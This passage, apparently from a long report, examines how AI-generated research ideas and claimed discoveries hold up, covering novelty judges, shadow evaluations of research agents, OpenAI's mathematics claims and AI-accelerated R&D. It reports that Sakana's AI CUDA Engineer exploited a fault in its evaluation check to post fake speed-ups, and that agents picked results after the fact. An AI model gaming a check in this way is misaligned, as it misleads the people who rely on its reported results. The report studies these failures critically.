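| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
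| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that language-model judges overrate machine-made questions. The size of the effect is uncertain because GPT-5.5 had five questions in each comparison and the human authors had one. If a judge ranked six equally good questions at random, one of GPT-5.5's five would come first 83% of the time, which is close to the rate in Gemini's scores. The experts' verdict is harder to dismiss because they preferred the human authors' question even to the best of the five. But there were just two experts, and they agreed with each other in only 60% of cases.

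The experts found many machine questions narrow, more like small changes to a background paper than a new direction. Gemini also rated the machine questions as narrower when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked it about this directly. On a scale from 0 to 3, where a higher score means that a question stays closer to one source, it gave the authors' questions 0.47 and GPT-5.5's 1.35. GPT-5.5's score counts only the broadest of every five questions, which should have worked in its favour. Apparently, the judge could already recognise narrowness but had not treated it as a lack of novelty.

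Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also reverse a model's verdict. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) paired ideas that conference reviewers had praised as original with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked six language models to choose the more novel one. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not. When they left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%.

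These accuracy figures assume that the praised human idea is always the more novel one. A computer science professor who compared 30 of the pairs blind chose the human idea every time. The instability doesn't depend on that assumption, because two different answers about the same pair can't both be right.

Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five relevant abstracts to read. This helped some judges by at most 16 points, made little difference to others, and made verdicts significantly worse on ideas from certain other models. In one example, a judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after reading separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another, a judge that had recognised an idea as a mixture of familiar parts called it novel after reading five abstracts, apparently because none of them described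 the same mixture.

The first kind of error is a particular risk in architecture research. A judge that had read separate papers on the two ideas behind DeltaNet might well have dismissed DeltaNet too.

A more thorough search didn't solve the problem. Sternlicht and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol search the web without limit before judging single ideas. It scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did with the five abstracts and cost ten times as much. Two specialised novelty judges, including the one from AI Scientist-v2, did worse than a cheap, simple prompt to the same model.

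Language models seem better at judging soundness. In *LigBench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of ideas from similar conference papers and compared their choices with the reviewers' scores. GPT-5 picked the idea that reviewers had rated sounder in 83% of pairs and the one they had rated higher overall in 82%. The older GPT-4o scored 75% and 55%. GPT-5's mistakes were mostly on pairs that the reviewers had scored almost equally. The papers came from conferences in 2024 and 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on some of the reviews.

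The comparison left out novelty, which Wang and colleagues measured differently. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research in which machine-written reviews focused on technical validity, with less attention to novelty than in expert reviews.

### Ideas on paper and ideas in practice

Human reviewers can misjudge an idea too, especially before anybody has tried it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) follows up the team's earlier blind study, in which experts rated ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human experts. That system is the Stanford idea generator whose filter appears in Liu's audit.

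For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the result. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after they were carried out.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
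|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the machine ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas also ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. So the study is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the machine ideas on paper, but weak evidence that those ideas turned out worse than the human ones.

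The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't change how new it is. Perhaps a full paper made the overlap with earlier work easier to see, or the second group of reviewers was stricter about novelty. Either way, a novelty rating depends on more than the idea itself.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so these results are out of date as a measure of the quality of machine ideas. In a newer blind test, Mishra and colleagues asked 20 researchers to compare machine-made solutions to problems from recent papers with the solutions proposed in those papers. When the researchers had a preference, they found the machine's solution more original 65% of the time and more likely to solve the problem 74% of the time. But nobody carried out the machine's solutions, and Si's results suggest that such ratings could fall a long way if somebody did.

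Reviewers may also miss borrowed ideas because they aren't looking for them. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that 50 machine-made research documents contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. The experts scored a document 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and 4 if a large part of the method came from two or three papers without credit.

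Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) received a score of 4 or 5 that the source papers' authors confirmed. The share rises to 36% if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach those authors. The confirmed cases included two of four documents from Si's first study and three of ten from AI Scientist, even though developers had published these documents as good examples.

The experts looked only at machine-made documents, so the result doesn't show how many human proposals would fail the same search. A document that scored 4 could also be a useful new combination of earlier work that it should have cited. The finding is mainly a reason for caution about the earlier ratings, because reviewers who score an idea for novelty may not know the paper it came from.

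Most of these documents came from Si's generator and had already passed its filter, which removed only about 1% of proposals. In Liu's audit, the same filter rejected 96% of new ideas. Liu and colleagues used a newer model as the judge and supplied a pool of closely related papers, whereas the original filter searched for papers itself. How strict a filter is seems to depend heavily on the model and the papers it is given, so an audit of one version may be a poor guide to another.

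### What does an accepted paper show?

Some developers have submitted machine-made papers to ordinary peer review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount the best-known case in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In 2025, three papers by AI Scientist-v2 entered blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. That year, the main ACL conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

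The workshop result shows that AI Scientist-v2 could produce a paper that reviewers found acceptable when they judged it like any other submission. It is much weaker evidence of how often the system does good research. Such papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If a mediocre paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 49% with three submissions and 89% with ten. AI Scientist-v2's makers did disclose that they submitted three. But according to Liu's survey of such systems, a person chooses which of its ideas to develop, so some selection happens before any paper is written.

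Peer review is also partly random. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees independently review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence of a paper's quality, especially an acceptance at a workshop, where the standard is usually lower.

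### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test, called a shadow evaluation, in which the reviewers know the subject much better. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The Personas paper studied the structure of the characters that language models can adopt and how far people can control them. The TabPFN paper covered models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differs from what a model was given before.

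The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had $3,000 to spend on the language model, separate credits for graphics processors, a virtual computer and full web access. The deadline was five days, but Kirgis and colleagues extended it to six after both agents submitted drafts that fell short of their own standard. The researchers also repaired a fault in the scaffold and asked for more readable versions of the papers, but gave no hints about the research questions.

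The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. They also found a few minor results interesting, but they clearly rejected both papers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
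| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The Personas paper got its best mark for originality, so a lack of new ideas was not its main problem. The grader, David Africa, called the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had chosen its results after the fact.

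From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes:

1. The agents had poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. They tested ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and presented weak negative results as findings. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".
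2. They responded to criticism without much creativity. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments.
3. They didn't backtrack far enough. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a new one, even though it had more than 100 hours left.
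4. They used their resources badly. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again.
5. They lost track of their instructions. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

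Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, gives the two budget figures as $1,130 and $1,235, which match the paper's percentages if they are the amounts spent.

The Dublin agent got stuck in a similar way, but it could use an accuracy score to check whether a change had worked. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what counted as progress.

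A separate copy of the model read each draft like a conference referee and never recommended acceptance. This doesn't show that it could tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Its usual verdict was "weak reject", which was milder than the human graders' verdicts. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

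To check whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a real dataset, a clear improvement, but it again made no new contribution and ran experiments that were too small. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one or write the paper.

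### How much weight can two papers bear?

Kirgis and colleagues admit that two papers are a small sample and may not represent other kinds of AI research. The graders knew a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, which could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs.

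These biases probably don't explain the rejections. The agents' own AI reviewers had no stake in the question and found many of the same faults. The team also reported results that went against sceptical expectations. It surveyed twelve of its collaborators before the runs, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents got past every obstacle except one fault in OpenClaw. The median forecast for a "weak accept" or better was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising.

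A more serious gap is that no person attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors took months and used far more computing, and they might also have rejected a paper that a capable doctoral student wrote in a week. The agents also had to submit something, while a researcher with no good result could have waited. The test therefore shows that the agents' papers fell well short of a strong finished paper, but not how the agents compare with a person under the same limits. The agents left money and time unused, which suggests that a longer deadline alone wouldn't have helped them much.

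Better models might write better papers. In pilot runs with its reasoning mode switched off, Opus 4.8 reviewed the literature less carefully and wrote much worse papers, so the results depend on how well the model thinks. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to use it, along with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a larger set of papers.

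Neither question was about designing an architecture. An agent designing one would have a score to guide it. It would still have to choose a fault worth fixing and recognise when a small test was too weak to rule out an idea, and the agents here did both badly.

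## How have claimed discoveries fared when outsiders checked them?

Outsiders can check some machine-made results by calculation, without relying on a reviewer's opinion. Checking others requires a search of the literature, a working chip or access to a company's training data. The best-known cases come from mathematics, computing and biology. Few concern neural-network architecture, but claims to have discovered a new architecture must pass the same kinds of check.

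### A result that anyone can multiply out

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve uses language models to edit a program repeatedly, and builds on the versions that score best. The ordinary method needs 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49.

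Saving one multiplication matters more when the entries are themselves matrices. A program can split a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, then split each block the same way, for five levels in total. Strassen's method then takes $49^5$ multiplications, or about 282 million. The new method takes $48^5$, or about 255 million, which is about 10% fewer. It isn't necessarily faster on a chip, because additions and memory traffic also take time.

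The whole discovery is a list of coefficients $u$, $v$ and $w$. If $a$ and $b$ are the entries of the two matrices and $c$ the entries of the answer, the method computes

$$m_r = \Big(\sum_{i,j} u^{(r)}_{ij}\, a_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{k,l} v^{(r)}_{kl}\, b_{kl}\Big), \qquad c_{pq} = \sum_{r=1}^{48} w^{(r)}_{pq}\, m_r$$

DeepMind published the method's coefficients, so outsiders could check for themselves that it works. The check involves expanding the products and comparing the resulting $16 \times 16 \times 16 = 4{,}096$ coefficients with those of ordinary matrix multiplication, which a short program does almost instantly.

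Outsiders did question how new it was. In 1968 the computer scientist Shmuel Winograd had published a trick based on this identity:

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1 + y_2)(x_2 + y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2$$

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but $x_1x_2$ depends only on a row of the first matrix and $y_1y_2$ only on a column of the second, so a program can compute each once and reuse it. For 4 × 4 matrices, this takes 32 multiplications for the entries, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns, which also adds up to 48. Two years later, Abraham Waksman reduced the number to 46.

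However, Winograd's identity holds only if $x_2y_2 = y_2x_2$, which is usually false for matrices, so his method and Waksman's fail when the entries are blocks rather than numbers. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks. So does a method with 47 multiplications that an earlier DeepMind system found, but only in arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$. The claim to have improved on Strassen therefore holds for complex matrices and methods that work on blocks, which is narrower than many headlines suggested. Other researchers soon adapted AlphaEvolve's method so that it no longer needs complex numbers.

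### What a Lean proof guarantees

Mathematicians can't check a long proof by expanding a formula, but they can write it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The writer defines the objects, states the theorem and supplies the proof. A small core program then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules. Lean also lets the writer assume extra axioms or leave gaps to fill in later, so readers still have to check for both, but Lean can list them.

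Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes this check as the crucial part of verification that people still have to do. Even a small convention can cause a mismatch. For example, when Lean subtracts non-negative whole numbers, it stops at zero, so $3 - 5 = 0$. A theorem that $a - b$ is never negative is therefore true under Lean's convention but false for ordinary subtraction.

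The most prominent Lean proof by an AI system concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who settles whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time, a breakdown called a singularity. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased model had proved this can happen. The proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth external force.

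The word "smooth" shows why someone has to compare the statements. Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already built singularities by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions. Their work fell short of the prize conditions, Quanta Magazine explains, because the combined force was not smooth enough. If the Lean code had defined smoothness too loosely, it might have certified something close to what the two had already proved.

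Nobody has reported that mistake, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found another mismatch, between the Lean code and the proof in OpenAI's written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

If they did, the theorem is probably true, but Lean has checked only one of the proofs, and the one people are trying to read may still contain errors. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe this 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

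The Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in an approved academic outlet, withstand at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

Outsiders can check much less of OpenAI's later claim about another Clay problem. On 26 October 2026 the company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which is behind much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, meaning that it has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI did not release the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists will decide what to do with it. Until other people can read the proof or a formal version of it, the only evidence for the claim is OpenAI's statement.

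### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families. A family may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts cover many fields, and some claim progress on famous problems. One claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The still unproved Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2.

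The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. If each family answered one of them, the success rate would be about 9%. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved other, less interesting problems. Some of the published proofs may also be wrong.

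By late November, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results had no Lean proof.

The first errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* says the three withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs.

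Reports differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in its own audit. If OpenAI is right, the episode is better evidence of how well the company checks its own work than of how well outside review works.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean has not checked.

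Experts have looked at small parts of the collection. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one was formally verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

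A badly written paper can still contain a correct proof, but poor writing makes errors harder to find. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the results, and the model called at least one prominent claim "a serious hallucination". This is poor evidence against the claim, since a language model can be as wrong about somebody else's proof as about its own. A Lean proof would settle the question much more reliably, provided somebody checked that the formal statement matched the claim.

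### Was the answer already in print?

Proving a theorem correct doesn't show that it is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, objected at once. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the site listed a problem as "open" if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

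The solutions were real, and finding them was useful because the papers on such problems are scattered and use different terms for the same things. The mistake was to assume a problem was unsolved because one person's list gave no solution. ASI-ARCH's novelty check had a similar weakness, since it compared new architectures only with the system's own earlier ones.

A later result on an Erdős problem went further than finding old papers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an unreleased model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture proposed a limit on how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says the disproof has already inspired further work. If so, that is good evidence that the answer was not already in the literature, although OpenAI is not a neutral judge of its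 own influence.

The ten advances, published in August, show that a claimed discovery can be only partly new. They filled 249 pages, and each came with a Lean certificate, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. After reading the paper in detail, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent mathematical papers without properly citing them.

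Lean couldn't have detected the borrowed argument, because it checks only whether a proof is valid. The theorems may still be new, since people also prove new theorems with other people's methods. But a reader who trusted the announcement would have credited the model with someone else's ideas.

One earlier paper can refute a claim of novelty, but no search can prove that such a paper doesn't exist. The best available evidence of novelty is that specialists have searched hard and found nothing. Such searches take time, especially when hundreds of results arrive together. In October, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile did notice that the manuscripts he looked at cited other mathematicians better than before.

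### When the measurement is wrong

An automated search for gains in speed or efficiency can find faults in the measuring program as easily as real improvements. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code.

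People who downloaded and ran Sakana's kernels soon got different results. One kernel that Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster turned out to be about three times slower. The cause was a fault in the evaluation program, which ran the standard code to get the correct answer and then ran the new kernel to check that its output matched. The kernel's output could apparently land in memory that still held the correct answer, so a kernel could skip most of the work and pass. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way around the check.

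A 150-fold speed-up over code that specialists had already tuned should have been a warning. ASI-ARCH guarded against implausibly good results by discarding any network whose loss was suspiciously low. The error came out quickly because Sakana had published the kernels and anyone with a suitable graphics processor could time them.

Nobody outside the company can yet do the same with Frostbite, a processor from the Californian startup Architect Labs. The company says its AI agents discovered, designed and verified the processor, including a new instruction set (the basic commands that a processor understands). Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* gives the company's figures for performance per watt, compared with a conventional processor core of similar size:

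| Programs | Frostbite's advantage |
|---|---|
| All 25 | 4.59 times |
| 10 used to tune the design | 6.02 times |
| 15 held out until the final evaluation | 3.83 times |
| Best held-out program (image convolution) | 23.12 times |
| Worst held-out program (recursive Fibonacci numbers) | 1.15 times |

Holding back 15 programs was good practice, and their average of 3.83 is the fairer figure. The drop from 6.02 suggests that the agents partly fitted the design to the tuning programs, though the held-out programs may also suit the processor less well. The held-out average depends a lot on image convolution, and the other 14 programs average about 3.4.

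The larger uncertainty is the comparison itself. Frostbite exists only as a simulated design, so the power figures are estimates, and the company says it can't name the other core for legal reasons. That core runs instructions strictly in order, a much simpler approach than most laptop and server processors use. Architect Labs plans to test against those processors too, and eventually to release Frostbite's design, which would let other people run their own simulations and choose their own baseline.

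The design is also only partly original. Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, which date from 1990. These are graphs in which pairs of connected nodes can be rewritten in any order with the same result. To place five queens on a small chessboard so that none attacks another, Frostbite carries out 3,183 small operations, but the longest chain that must run in order has only 262 steps, so about 12 operations are ready at any time. In another feature, called work stealing, idle parts of the chip take work from busy ones. The company stresses that no human specified this feature, but programmers have used the technique for decades, so the agents may have learned it from their training data.

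### Who made the discovery?

Even when a result is correct and new, people may have contributed more to it than the announcement suggests. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked 20 to examine more closely.

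One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside the genes for an unusual reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic said its researchers only wrote the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments. The company doesn't yet know what the system does, and other scientists have not reviewed the preprint.

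Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he told CNN Claude's result was "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had not published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

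Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them. It also said it knew of no published description of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* points out that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

Both sides could be right. Claude may have found the pattern without help from Mestre's data, even though it was not the first to find it. That would be fairly strong evidence of ability, since his group's work shows that the pattern was worth specialists' attention. If his data reached the model, the search would be much less impressive.

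An outside auditor could search Claude's training data for Mestre's text. Anthropic could also rerun the agents' search with a model it finished training before his group made the finding, which he says was more than a year ago. If that model made the same finding, it would clear up the doubt, but a failure might only mean that the older model is less capable. Publishing the exact prompts would also help, by showing how much the scientists had told the agents about what to look for.

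A similar dispute surrounds the Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems with several AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved a Clay problem. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

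OpenAI's own account also shows how much people steered the agents. People gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes once a related result made it look promising. They used another AI tool to pass the most useful insights between groups. Around 10,000 agents in the successful group reached the proof about 88 hours after the start. The agents seem to have done the mathematics, building on the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, while people decided where to direct the effort.

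OpenAI says that people did much less for most of the October manuscripts. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. The company has not published the prompts either. Some mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the problems, which would mean it did more than OpenAI has claimed. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specific questions.

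### Four things to establish

An evaluator has to establish that a claimed discovery is correct, new and important, and that the machine made it. Evidence for one of these does little to establish the others. For example, a Lean proof can show that a theorem is true even if the theorem is old or trivial, and a complete log can show that a machine did the work even if the work was poor.

Other people would have to retrain a new neural-network architecture and compare it with a fair baseline to see whether the gain is real. Specialists would have to search earlier papers and code for the same mechanism to see whether it is new. The developers would need to publish the prompts and every human intervention to show how much the AI system did itself. The architecture's importance would depend on whether it still helps in large networks or teaches designers something they can use elsewhere.

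A result's importance is the hardest thing to judge early. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, including one that would speed up a standard algorithm by a tiny amount. He argues that judging the results by their direct uses misses how mathematics progresses. He has no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in the papers, they could do new things with them, some of practical value. His argument depends on people or other AI systems being able to understand the proofs, and so far many of the experts who have tried to read them have struggled.

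## How much does AI already speed up its own development?

The companies that train the largest AI models use them in their own research, and some publish figures on how much this helps. Most of the figures concern code and experiments, and they provide very little evidence about whether an AI system changed the next model's architecture.

### What the laboratories measure

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, the system that found a new way to multiply matrices, had also improved a kernel used to train Gemini, Google's language model. The change made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to write its programs, so Gemini models helped speed up the training of their successors.

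The 23% kernel speedup cut total training time by only 1% because the kernel was a small part of training. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 81% of its old time, so a 1% overall saving means the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel could have saved no more than that. Gemini's architecture stayed the same, because a kernel determines how a chip carries out a calculation, not which calculations the network contains.

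Anthropic tracks its models' progress with a programming task in which a Claude model has to speed up code that trains a small language model. Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude did improve, but the factor of 52 also depends on how slow the original code was. A high score doesn't require a new architecture, because the task is to do the same training in less time.

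Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads". It put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the estimate depends on Claude's assessment of its own work. The figure covers all AI research and development, so work on architecture could be a large part of the 26% or none of it.

OpenAI has set a target for a more independent system. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. This target doesn't measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research now.

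### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. All of the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR, the group that ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, disagree.

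Suppose that coding takes half of a research project's time. The other half goes on waiting for training runs, choosing what to test and working out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and changes nothing else, the project takes

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{12} \approx 0.54$$

of its former time, so it goes about 1.85 times as fast. If the coding took no time at all, the project would still go only twice as fast.

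The same assumption is hard to reconcile with the eightfold increase in code. In a comment on Kwa's note, a reader argues that if every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, faster coding can at most double the amount of code too. So either researchers now use code in place of some other work, or much of the extra code does little for research. Another comment suggests that a company could test many more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

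Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls in October, those using the company's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

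Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test of how much AI speeds up a company's work. It compares Anthropic as it is now with a version that has no AI, but where all technical staff can do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. If the company would be equally happy with either, AI has made its labour four times as fast. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached this level.

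### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time.

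*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's account at length. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trains them, and figures for computing, staff and spending on AI agents. METR also read internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own, and held about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded the most sensitive subjects, and Anthropic refused a few data requests. METR's work was not entirely independent, because two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and did some of the analysis.

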